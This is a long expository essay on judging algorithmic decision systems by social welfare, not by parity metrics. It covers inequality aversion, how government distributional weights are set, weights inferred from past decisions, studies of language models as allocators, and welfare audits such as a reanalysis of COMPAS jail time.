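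A welfare-maximising planner can admit a fixed share of the population to a programme. Each person admitted adds their expected merit, multiplied by a welfare weight ψ for their group, to the social score, so the planner admits people in order of weighted merit. Multiplying every score in a group by the same number does not change the order within that group, so this is the same as ranking each group by predicted merit and giving each its own cut-off. If the disadvantaged group's weight is 1.25 times the advantaged group's, and the advantaged group's cut-off is a predicted score of 60, the disadvantaged group's cut-off is 60/1.25 = 48.

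The weight affects only the cut-offs. To rank people within each group as accurately as possible, the planner gives the model every informative feature, including group membership. A model that cannot tell rich borrowers from poor ones has to interpret frequent changes of address the same way for both, and so misjudges people in each group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018), an earlier test on college admissions, found that including variables such as race can raise both equity and efficiency.

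This welfare function differs from Atkinson's in two ways. First, it weights people by group, not by how well off they are, which gives up the symmetry axiom. Rambachan and colleagues motivate the weights by supposing that members of the disadvantaged group have lower utility, and note that the result extends to weights that vary with other features. Second, in their hiring example the planner adds up workers' output, which is merit. Kasy would object that this leaves out what the job does for the worker. The mathematics is the same if the gain to the person admitted replaces output, an interpretation Rambachan and colleagues sketch in an appendix.

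### When the labels are biased

Surprisingly, the theorem holds even when the data are biased. Suppose an employer wants to predict productivity but has only performance reviews, and managers may have rated some groups unfairly low. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should still train an accurate model of the reviews, then use prior beliefs about the managers to convert its predictions into predictions of productivity. The planner should ignore the reviews only if they carry no information about productivity. Even if better workers received lower reviews, the reviews would be useful to a planner who knew this.

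Suppose managers give good reviews to 80% of productive workers in Group 0, 60% of productive workers in Group 1, and no unproductive workers. The model predicts that an applicant from Group 1 has a 45% chance of a good review. A planner who knows the managers' habits divides 45% by 0.6 and concludes that the applicant has a 75% chance of being productive. An applicant from Group 0 has the same chance of being productive if the model predicts a 60% chance of a good review.

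The correction comes entirely from the planner's beliefs, because the data establish only the 45% figure. That figure is consistent with a 75% chance of productivity if managers overlook two in five productive workers, and with a 56% chance if they overlook one in five. More reviews would not distinguish between the two. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the data only partly determine the quantity of interest. The theorem therefore guarantees the best decision given the planner's beliefs. If the planner underestimates the bias, the cut-off for Group 1 stays too high, and the planner cannot detect the error from the records.

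Bias that varies within a group is even harder to correct. If managers underrate only women who have taken parental leave, the model ranks women in the wrong order, and a lower cut-off for all women selects some of the wrong ones. The theorem covers this case only if the planner has an estimate of the bias for every combination of features, and I doubt that any personnel department has one.

If a planner uses Atkinson's function, concern for equity can also change what the model has to predict. Take two people who each earn 20 and would gain 6 on average from training. One is sure to gain 6, while the other has an even chance of gaining 16 or losing 4. At ε = 0, training either person adds the same amount to the score. At ε = 1, training the first adds 0.26 and training the second only 0.18, because each unit lost counts for more than each unit gained. A planner averse to inequality therefore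 needs a forecast of the spread of outcomes, while one with ε = 0 needs only the average. Both still want accurate forecasts, so the result holds in that respect, but a model that predicts only average gains will not serve both.

### Predicting need or predicting gain

Many programmes predict only how people would fare without help, and put those who would fare worst first. Sharma and Wilder call this risk-based targeting. It could be right if the evaluator cares a great deal about the worst off, or if those at greatest risk would also gain most from help.

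*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya to compare targeting the households that would gain most with targeting the most deprived. The working paper covers 4,749 eligible households. A machine-learning model used characteristics that a programme could observe in advance to predict each household's consumption without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise it. The most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains, but the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the half with the largest predicted gains. Across a conventional range of welfare functions, including one as curved as the logarithm, a welfare-maximising planner chose at least as many of the most affected households as of the most deprived. The published version concludes that targeting on deprivation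 alone is unattractive unless the planner is extremely redistributive.

Haushofer and colleagues found that young and old household heads were more common among the most deprived households, while middle-aged heads were more common among the households that gained most from cash. A welfare-maximising planner would therefore tend to select households with middle-aged heads at a higher rate than a poverty-targeted programme would, and neither policy aims for equal selection rates across age groups. They also point out that their findings concern one intervention, and that a government could give cash to those who gain most from it while removing the barriers that stop the poorest from gaining. These barriers may be especially high for migrants, minorities and households headed by women.

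Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, repeated the comparison on five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. In most of these trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk explained little of the variation in gains. When the model could predict gains well, choosing people by predicted gain produced substantially better results than choosing them by risk. This held in most cases even when the evaluator gave more weight to people at high risk or scored outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities, which ranks distributions as Atkinson's function does at ε = 1.

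Predicting well is a demanding condition. Sharma and Wilder met it by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no real programme can do. The model could not estimate individual gains accurately enough from the features that most of the trials had recorded. Biased estimates were less of a problem. When Sharma and Wilder distorted the trial data to mimic observational records, an evaluator with ε = 0 still often did better with the distorted estimates than with risk scores.

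### Systems that optimise a welfare function

Economists have also built methods that learn a decision rule directly from data by maximising a score that penalises inequality. According to the review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Kitagawa and Tetenov's 2021 method weights people by rank, much like the function behind the Gini coefficient. Terschuur extended the approach in 2025 to other aims, such as equality of opportunity and mobility between generations.

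Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, tested how such a planner would treat racial groups. They used records of 3,010 young American men from the 1960s and 1970s and asked which half of them a planner should give college subsidies. One planner maximises the average log wage, and another maximises the average for the worst-off quarter. Neither objective includes race.

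| Planner maximises | Black men subsidised | Other men subsidised | Average log wage | Average in the worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average | 83.2% | 39.9% | 6.888 | 6.277 |
| The average of the worst-off quarter | 99.9% | 34.8% | 6.812 | 6.448 |

The change lowers the typical wage by about 7% and raises wages in the worst-off quarter by about 19%. Burgh and Melo call the first planner risk-neutral, but averaging log wages amounts to ε = 1 for wages, so both rows come from planners who care about inequality. The black men in the data had lower wages without college and larger estimated gains from it, and both facts favoured selecting them. Selection rates this far apart would fail demographic parity under either planner.

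I would not rely on the sizes of these estimates. To separate the effect of college from the abilities of those who attend, the method uses whether a man lived in a county with a four-year college, which is only weakly related to finishing college in these data. The estimate behind the calculation implies that a degree quadruples wages. A planner who ignored that people choose whether to attend college would agree closely with Burgh and Melo's planner on who was badly off, but the two planners' estimates of who would gain were unrelated, and they would treat about a quarter of the men differently.

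The same method made almost no difference on data from a US job-training programme with 9,872 adults. The estimates suggest that only 22% of them would gain. With places for half the sample, both planners treated exactly that 22%, because there was room for everyone expected to benefit. With places for a tenth, the two planners disagreed on 8% of assignments, and the worst-off quarter gained a negligible 0.005 in log earnings. The gains were small compared with the existing gaps between people and only weakly related to who was poor. Inequality aversion changes the treatment of groups when help is scarce and can alter who is at the bottom. An evaluator can check both conditions before choosing an ε.

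Adding a welfare floor to an ordinary training objective has different effects. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, raising the floor closed the gaps in error rates by giving nearly everyone the favourable prediction. Heidari and colleagues also tried it on a model that predicts the safety of 1,994 American communities, with non-white-majority communities as the protected group. As the floor rose, the gap between the groups in how much the model underestimated safety fell to zero, while the gap in how much it overestimated safety shrank but did not disappear. The gap in average predictions, the counterpart of demographic parity, narrowed at first and then widened again.

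The model met a high welfare floor mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. When the outcome depends exactly linearly on the features, this is provably the best solution. At ε = 0.5, a floor 10% above the welfare of perfectly accurate predictions adds 0.21 to everyone's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same amount to both groups' scores doesn't change the difference between them, so a floor on total welfare can coexist with any gap in selection. Setting the floor too high inflates everyone's predictions instead of helping the worst off.

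Other recent work studies how to allocate scarce resources, where no such shortcut exists. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) considers people who could act to reverse a system's rejection but who compete for limited capacity. An inequality-averse objective substantially raised the lowest outcomes while reducing the total only slightly. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) compares a welfare-maximising environmental policy with one that minimises the disparity between richer and poorer areas. The disparity-minimising policy reduced the benefit to low-poverty areas. It needed a budget of at least 30% to guarantee those areas at least what welfare maximisation gave them on a 20% budget, and it then left a wider disparity than it would have without that guarantee.

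## How averse to inequality should the welfare function be, and who decides?

In the training-course example where the poorer group gained somewhat less from the course, raising ε from 0 to 2 increased that group's places from 40 to 75 out of 100. Anyone who judges a decision system by welfare needs a reason for choosing one ε over another, and has to decide whose reasons count.

### How much may leak

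Atkinson's leaky bucket, which the American economist Arthur Okun made famous in 1975, shows what a value of ε means in practice. If the giver has r times the receiver's income, the largest acceptable leak from a small transfer is

$$1 - r^{-\varepsilon}.$$

| ε | Giver has twice the income | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% | 99% |

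As the bottom right corner shows, someone who chooses ε = 2 must accept taking $100 from a person on $200,000 even if a person on $20,000 receives barely more than one dollar of it. Someone who chooses ε = 0.5 must refuse a transfer from a person on $40,000 to a person on $20,000 if 30 cents of each dollar is lost.

Most decision systems don't transfer cash between people, but the same ratios apply when they allocate scarce places. At ε = 2, a city with one place left should give it to an applicant with an income of $20,000 rather than one with an income of $40,000, unless the higher-income applicant would gain more than four times as much.

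### What surveys find

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, put the question to a representative sample of 2,068 British adults in August 2025. They measured how well a person's life is going by life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10. Respondents first rated their own lives. Then they used sliders running from 0 to 100 to show how valuable it is to move somebody up by one point from each starting level. Layard and Oparina fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answers were:

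| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median respondent thought it about half as valuable to lift someone from 9 to 10 as from 2 to 3. The value of ε that best fits the answers is 0.48, which makes social welfare roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. These weights can change which policy is chosen. If one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9, counting every one-point gain equally favours the second. The survey weights favour the first, which scores 100,000 against 75,000.

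About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and the estimate for them is −0.10, close to no aversion to inequality. Among people who said the questions made complete sense, it is 0.61. The confused respondents tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate how much the public cares. That is plausible, though people can also give equal values deliberately. Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the largest sum of happiness, would have done so, and someone who shares his view may well find the question odd. The slider could also have raised the estimate, because it stopped at 100 and so nobody could rate a later step above the first one.

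Other ways of asking give very different numbers. Cooper and co-authors offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a move from 2 to 4 counts as 100, their answers value a move from 8 to 10 at between about 2 and 13, depending on how the answers are combined. In Layard and Oparina's data, the same move is worth more than 50. In Atkinson's function, the gamble figures correspond to an ε of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. Research on income shows a similar split. When researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between two whole societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, it is between 1 and more than 3. Choices between gambles probably reflect dislike of risk as well as dislike of inequality. But risk can't be the whole explanation, because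 the redistribution and whole-society questions both concern inequality and still give different results.

Applying the 0.48 to income would be a mistake, because it measures only priority for the badly off and leaves out the fact that an extra pound does less for people with higher incomes. Suppose an extra pound raises life satisfaction in inverse proportion to income, and one person has £15,000 and a satisfaction of 6 while another has £60,000 and a satisfaction of 8. The pound raises the poorer person's satisfaction four times as much, and the priority from the survey multiplies this by 1.15, so a pound for the poorer person should count about 4.6 times as much. Putting 0.48 straight into Atkinson's function for income would make it count only 1.9 times as much.

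Estimated aversion to inequality also depends on who is asked. It is 0.14 among people who rate their own lives at 10 and 0.57 among those at 3 or 4. It is 0.55 for adults under 35 and 0.36 for those over 55. Layard and Oparina call the choice an ethical question without a scientific answer, and they use medians partly because they think the median voter's view should decide. A country with an older electorate would then use a welfare function less averse to inequality. That would be democratic, but young people on low incomes might object.

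### The weights governments have used

Some governments have already picked a number. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current British guidance on judging public spending, has a formula for the weight on a pound that goes to a particular group:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}.$$

A pound is weighted at 2.46 for a group on half the national median income and at 0.41 for a group on twice the median. The group's income and the median are both adjusted for household size and make-up. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one.

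The Treasury took its figure of 1.3 from a review of international evidence. It presents the figure as an estimate of how quickly extra money becomes less useful as income rises, not as a measure of how much Britain cares about the poor. Yet HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers costs and benefits in the distant future, sets the same quantity at 1.0 while listing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. So a British official uses a different exponent to value a pound to a poorer household today than to value a pound to a later, presumably richer generation.

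Applying the weights also requires working out who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for using the weights on transport projects and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. If a new railway line pushes up rents, some of the gain goes to landlords, and the weight for tenants is wrong for that share.

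The United States tried something similar and stopped. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added weights built like the British ones, with an exponent of 1.4, to Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it that February on the president's order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also restored the 2003 circular, under which agencies add up dollars without weights.

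The dispute over the American weights is about what counts as neutral. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function, that they penalise households above the median, and that they could cause substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to losses of property. For example, suppose an agency must choose between a flood barrier that would save $100,000 for a household on twice the median income and one that would save $15,000 for a household on half the median. With an exponent of 1.4, the first saving counts as $38,000 and the second as $40,000, so the agency chooses the second barrier.

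The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights by arguing that they make each recorded dollar stand for the same amount of well-being, whoever receives it. On that view, an analysis without weights is the biased one. If 1.4 is right, adding up unweighted dollars counts a unit of well-being 2.6 times as much for a household with twice the median income as for one at the median. The flood example is uncomfortable either way, partly because the richer household could pay for its own barrier or compensate the poorer one, though it might never do so.

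### Working backwards from decisions

Even if a lender never chooses a value for ε, its decisions fit some welfare weights better than others. Kasy and Abebe use this to infer bounds on the weights from the decisions. Suppose selecting a person costs c. A planner who gives that person a welfare weight of ω selects them if ω times their gain exceeds c. A selected person's weight must therefore be above c divided by their gain, and a rejected person's weight must be below it.

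Suppose a city runs a course that costs $300 a place, and an auditor has good estimates of what each applicant would gain.

| Applicant | Income | Gain | Decision | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Group 1 | $20,000 | $600 | Place | Above 0.50 |
| Ben, Group 1 | $20,000 | $500 | No place | Below 0.60 |
| Cara, Group 0 | $40,000 | $400 | Place | Above 0.75 |
| Dan, Group 0 | $40,000 | $200 | No place | Below 1.50 |

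If the weight depends only on income, this system gives a dollar a weight between 0.50 and 0.60 for someone on $20,000 and at least 0.75 for someone on $40,000, which is at least 1.25 times as much. In Atkinson's function, this ratio requires an ε of −0.32 or lower, which means a preference for inequality. The system also satisfies demographic parity exactly, since it gives a place to one of the two applicants in each group.

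Hu and Chen prove a related result for classifiers. For any set of decisions a trained model produces, there are welfare weights under which a planner would make the same decisions. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they gain. The formula suits goods that come in amounts, such as hours of tutoring. We learn very little from it about a yes-or-no loan, because those weights make every applicant tie, so the planner could just as well have picked the people the model rejected. Kasy and Abebe's upper and lower limits are more useful there.

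Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied the idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor. Because the government had phased it in at random, in 320 villages first and 186 later, the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, children's health and schooling. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the programme's poverty score ranked 6,642 households.

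The Mexican programme's score placed indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones. Because indigenous households also gained much more from the money, this ranking is consistent with a welfare weight for them 11.7% below that of other households. With equal weights, the programme would have placed them about four times as high as comparable households. The Mexican government may not have intended to give them a lower weight. A ranking that favours the poor can come from extra concern for them, from equal concern when they gain more, or even from extra concern for the rich when the poor gain a great deal more, and one can't tell which without measuring the gains.

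The weight implied by the ranking fell by 0.14% for each 1% rise in income. Björkegren and colleagues measured gains in the logarithm of consumption, which already makes a peso count for less as people get richer, so the combined effect is close to an ε of 1.14 for money. They also surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021 and found that their priorities between households were broadly similar to the ranking's, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out real disagreement. Residents valued children's health and schooling more than the ranking implied.

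The method has limits that matter for an audit. It gives no value to any outcome the analyst leaves out. If officials are racially biased and the analyst leaves out race, the bias can show up as a preference about income. The method also can't separate mistaken beliefs from values, so an official who wrongly believed that indigenous households gained little would appear to care less about them. Björkegren and colleagues consider this useful, since the official could see the result and change the rule.

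Kasy and Abebe interpret the weights as a measure of social power, because the weights indicate whose gains a system treats as important. The right question about Ben's rejection is then who chose the city's objective and whether people like Ben had a say in it.

### Language models as allocators

Researchers have started to ask the same question of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models allocate tasks among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, over about 100 rounds in each of 63 simulations. A recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it received. Giving tasks to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, but spreading them out was more equal. Each allocator's score was its efficiency multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks.

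Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, accepting severe inequality for the sake of output. Their results make that hard to accept as a finding about values, because much of the inequality may come from poor allocation rather than preference. A simple rule that always picked from the most efficient recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while no language model got above 70. Assigning tasks at random scored better than 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5 at its high setting came last, and its allocations were both less equal and less efficient than GPT-4.1's, which no positive concern for output or equality explains. The models were also easy to influence. Limiting answer length made their allocations more unequal, and threats or temptations in the prompt made them fairer and less efficient.

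Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, division problems that people had solved in an earlier experiment. People often chose the split that left everyone about equally well off. The models rarely did, and leaned towards splits in which nobody would rather have another person's share. One of Hosseini and Khanna's illustrations has two people and three goods, and among the possible results are:

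| Result for the two people | Total | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 120 | Anyone with ε up to about 2 |
| 45 and 65 | 110 | Anyone with ε above about 2.1 |
| 35 and 35 | 70 | Nobody who judges by Atkinson's function |

The equal split throws one good away and leaves both people worse off than under either alternative, so it is levelling down.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equality. The same model therefore appeared to hold different values depending on whether it had to construct an answer or pick one. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the rankings are of little use now, but it is still hard to tell a model's priorities from its errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem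 by estimating the two together. Its utility function includes a term for the gap between two people's payoffs, which can count for or against an outcome.

### A political choice in a parameter

Critics of the welfare approach see this as a reason to distrust it. An exponent of 1.3 looks technical, and few of the people it affects could explain what it does, yet it determines how large a loss to one household a gain to another can justify. Surveys don't settle the number, since an official who wanted a low one could cite the studies of redistributive choices, and an official who wanted a high one could cite the comparisons of societies. In the United States, a change of president was enough to replace an exponent of 1.4 with no weights at all.

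Defenders reply that parity metrics involve the same kind of choice but make it less visible. Hu and Chen point out that training a model under fairness constraints offers little guidance on which constraint to use, although each one helps different people. An agency that adopts demographic parity for the training course has accepted an outcome in which a dollar for Cara outweighs a dollar for Ben, but it never had to write that down, so opponents have no number to dispute. The argument over Circular A-4, by contrast, was about a published figure.

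The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that ε is easier for the public to control. A rejected applicant can understand equal approval rates without any mathematics, and can complain when the rates differ. Few could do the same with an exponent like ε. And ε is only one of the choices hidden in a welfare score. Kasy and Abebe's procedure requires the auditor to decide, before an audit begins, which outcomes matter, which measure of welfare or inequality to use, and whom to include. A high ε won't protect rejected applicants if the auditor chooses the wrong outcome or leaves them out of the population.

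Reporting results for many values of ε is one way to reduce the power of the person who sets it. Officials using the Green Book are already expected to calculate switching values, the points at which a change in an assumption would overturn a recommendation, and an auditor can do the same for ε. In the grant scheme described earlier, the ranking flips near 0.77. The rule that helps the poorest applicant ranks higher at the government exponents of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4, while the rule with the larger total ranks higher at the values from surveys about taking from one person to give to another. Readers can then see which disagreements about ε change the ranking. If one system ranks higher at every ε from 0 to 3, nobody needs to settle which value in that range is right.

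Kasy and Abebe suggest reporting the effect on every percentile of the distribution by default, which avoids choosing an inequality aversion ε and lets readers apply their own weights. Someone still has to make a decision from those results, though, and giving a range for ε leaves the choice to them if the preferred option changes within that range.

### Aversion that depends on how well off people are

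Everything so far assumes that one value of ε suits good times and bad, but hospitals tend to treat the sickest first in normal conditions and, in a disaster, the patients most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, for example, made saving the most lives the main goal when ventilators run short.

Atkinson's function can't reproduce the switch, because multiplying everyone's outcome by the same number never changes its ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, drop that property and let the concern for the worst off grow with society's level of welfare. The difficulty is that the level of welfare itself depends on how much weight the worst off get. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients, whose chances of survival are 30% and 60%, and it would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5. A planner who goes by the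 average gives it to the stronger patient, which leaves chances of 30% and 90% and an average of 60%. A planner who goes by the worst off gives it to the weaker patient, and the lowest chance is then 45%. If the rule is to use the average only when welfare is below 50%, the first planner should have gone by the worst off, and the second should have gone by the average.

Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level the rule produces. In their simplest version, the welfare score v is

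$$v = (1 - v)\cdot\text{average} + v\cdot\text{lowest}, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{\text{average}}{1 + \text{average} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Treating the weaker patient scores 0.488 and treating the stronger one 0.462, so the ventilator goes to the weaker patient. Halving both patients' chances, to 15% and 30%, reverses the priority, because treating the stronger patient then scores 0.261 and treating the weaker one 0.253.

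They also work out the opposite pattern, in which concern for the worst off rises as welfare falls, and point to governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable students. In a recession, a lender could follow the first pattern and favour the borrowers who would gain most from help, or follow the second and favour those closest to losing their homes.

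## How can an auditor measure a system's effect on people's welfare?

An auditor who has chosen an ε can score a distribution of outcomes, but still has to find out which distribution the system produces. This is harder than a parity audit because it depends on how each person would have fared under a different decision, which isn't recorded anywhere.

Suppose that three years after applying, a lender's borrowers earn $45,000 on average and the applicants it refused earn $30,000. Part of this gap exists because the lender chose people with steadier jobs. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with the loan and Y⁰ without it. If the borrowers would have earned $43,000 on average without their loans, the loans added $2,000 on average, and the other $13,000 comes from differences that already existed between the two groups.

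To separate the two amounts, the auditor looks for applicants who were alike in everything that influenced the decision, some of whom got a loan and some of whom did not. Kasy points out that this is simpler with an algorithm than with a loan officer. An auditor who has all the features X that the system used knows that nothing else about the applicant affected the decision, so among people with the same features,

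$$P(Y^d \mid X) = P(Y \mid D = d, X), \quad d = 0, 1.$$

The auditor can then use the refused applicants to estimate how similar borrowers would have fared without a loan, and the borrowers to estimate how similar refused applicants would have fared with one. From these estimates, the auditor can work out the distribution of outcomes under any other lending rule by changing how often people with each set of features get a loan.

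Kasy notes in a footnote that the audit depends on some randomness in the decisions. If a lender approves everyone above a threshold and nobody below it, the auditor can only compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, which reveals little about anyone further away. The randomness can come from an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns people to different versions of its system, or from a bandit, an algorithm that keeps experimenting while it learns.

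### Kasy and Abebe's procedure

Kasy and Abebe set out an audit that starts with normative choices and ends with one number for each measure of welfare or inequality. In an invented example, a city has a workforce of 2,000, and 200 of them apply for a training course. Half of the applicants have been out of work for years, and the other half lost their jobs recently. The city now draws lots within each half, giving places to 40% of the long-term unemployed and 60% of the recently unemployed. It wants to know what would happen if it swapped those percentages.

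1. **Choose the outcome, the measure and the population.** Here they are annual earnings, Atkinson's function at ε = 1, and the whole workforce.
2. **Compute each person's influence on the measure.** This is roughly how much the measure would rise if the population contained slightly more people with that outcome. For Atkinson's function at ε = 1, it is ln y − W, the person's log earnings minus the average. For the variance, it is the squared distance from the mean, minus the variance.
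3. **Estimate how the decision changes that influence.** For people with features x, the auditor estimates n(x) = E[IF(Y¹) − IF(Y⁰) | X = x], where IF is the influence. The lottery makes this easy, since winners and losers differ only by chance.
4. **Work out how the new rule changes each person's chance of selection.** Call this change Δw(x).
5. **Add up.** The effect on the measure ν is

$$\Delta\nu = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w(x_i)\, n(x_i),$$

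where n is the number of applicants and α is the applicants' share of the population, here 0.1.

| | Long-term unemployed | Recently unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without and with the course | $20,000 and $25,000 | $40,000 and $48,000 |
| Effect of the course on influence | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| Change in the chance of a place | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Product | +0.045 | −0.036 |

The products average 0.004, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.0004, so the swap raises the workforce's equally distributed equivalent by 0.04%. At ε = 0 the swap lowers it instead, because average earnings fall by $300 per applicant, or $30 per worker.

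The choice of population can also reverse the result. Suppose the auditor measures inequality by the variance of earnings, and the workforce earns $60,000 on average. Raising someone's earnings from $40,000 to $48,000 then brings them closer to the average and reduces inequality. If the auditor counts only the 200 applicants, who earn about $33,000 on average, the same raise increases inequality. Atkinson's function avoids this problem because people whose outcomes stay the same do not affect its ranking.

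The method is a first-order approximation for most measures, so it works best for small changes to a system. The formula is exact for a score that is a plain average across people, such as Atkinson's W.

### Jail time under three versions of COMPAS

Kasy and Abebe tested their argument on the records behind the COMPAS dispute. They treated a score above 4 as the decision, rearrest within two years as merit, and days in jail as the outcome. To estimate how much a high score lengthens a jail stay, they used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's features, in this case race, sex, age, juvenile record, number of prior offences and the degree of the charge.

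They then recalculated jail time under three scenarios. The first, which they call affirmative action, lowers every black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The status quo leaves the scores unchanged. Perfect prediction gives a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else.

| | Scores adjusted by race | Status quo | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
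| Score above 4, black and white defendants | 49% and 47% | 59% and 35% | 52% and 40% |
| Reoffended, among those above 4 | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Mean days in jail, black and white defendants | 49.1 and 36.9 | 53.0 and 29.5 | 65.9 and 42.9 |
| Gap in mean days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Mean days in jail, everyone | 44.2 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Interquartile range of days, everyone | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

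Predictive parity improves from left to right, as the difference in reoffending among high scorers shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. Meanwhile, the interquartile range of jail time, the gap between the defendants at the 25th and 75th percentiles, more than doubles. An auditor who judged the scenarios by predictive parity would prefer the one with the most unequal jail time.

Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the racial groups also rises at each step, but their numbers support this only for the first step. The gap in mean jail time nearly doubles at that step, then falls from 23.5 to 23.0 days. The relative gap narrows more clearly. Black defendants' stays are 80% longer than white defendants' under the status quo and 54% longer under perfect prediction.

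All the jail times in the other two scenarios depend on an assumption that Kasy and Abebe call strong. They assume that among defendants with the same recorded features, whether a defendant got a high score is unrelated to how long they would have stayed in jail without one. But COMPAS uses questionnaire answers that are not among those features, and a judge knows things about the case that no dataset records. If defendants in more serious trouble tend to score higher for reasons the records leave out, the method counts their longer stays as an effect of the score.

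The estimates look too large. A chart in the paper puts the effect of a high score at roughly 70 to 90 days. Since 49% of defendants had high scores, the scores would account for about 39 of the 44 days that the average defendant spent in jail, and hardly anyone would have stayed long without them. The last column also seems wrong, because fewer black defendants have high scores under perfect prediction than under the status quo, yet their average stay rises by 13 days. A likely explanation is that a stay cannot fall below zero. Someone who spent three days in jail and loses a high score can save at most three days, while someone who gains a high score stays about 80 days longer. If so, much of the rise in inequality comes from how the calculation fills in missing stays.

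The comparison between the first two columns is safer, because giving fewer high scores to black defendants and more to white ones will narrow the gap as long as a high score lengthens a jail stay by any amount. But days in jail are only part of the welfare at stake. The perfect-prediction column includes the harm to jailed people who would have reoffended and leaves out the benefit to the people they would have victimized.

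### Outcomes that nobody observes

Missing merit data on rejected people, which researchers call the selective labels problem, also affects parity audits. An example is the earlier lender that approves only homeowners, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Repaid | 54 | 27 |
| Refused, repayment unknown | 40 | 70 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 57% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

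An auditor can check demographic parity, which fails, and predictive parity, which holds at 90%. Equal opportunity is out of reach. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved every creditworthy person in both groups. If all of them would have, it approved 54 out of 94 in Group 0 and 27 out of 97 in Group 1. (In the original example the true rates were 73% and 44%, but the lender's records cannot establish that.)

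Using data only on the people who were accepted can cause serious errors. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a system trained only on accepted people can learn to accept people who are similar across groups without making the groups as a whole any more equal. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker retrains a model on accepted people only. All of them succeed because the model rejected everyone who would have failed, and retraining then pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

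Liu and colleagues, the econometricians who study missing outcomes, note that accuracy measured on observed cases can be too high, for instance if the people whom judges refused bail would not have reoffended. For some measures, they calculate how high or low the true figure could be, whatever the missing outcomes are. A more precise answer requires assuming that accepted and rejected people with the same features would have done equally well. The auditor can then use the outcomes of accepted people to estimate those of similar rejected people, but only if the system accepted some people of every kind. The lender in the example never lends to non-owners, so its records contain no outcomes the auditor could use to estimate theirs.

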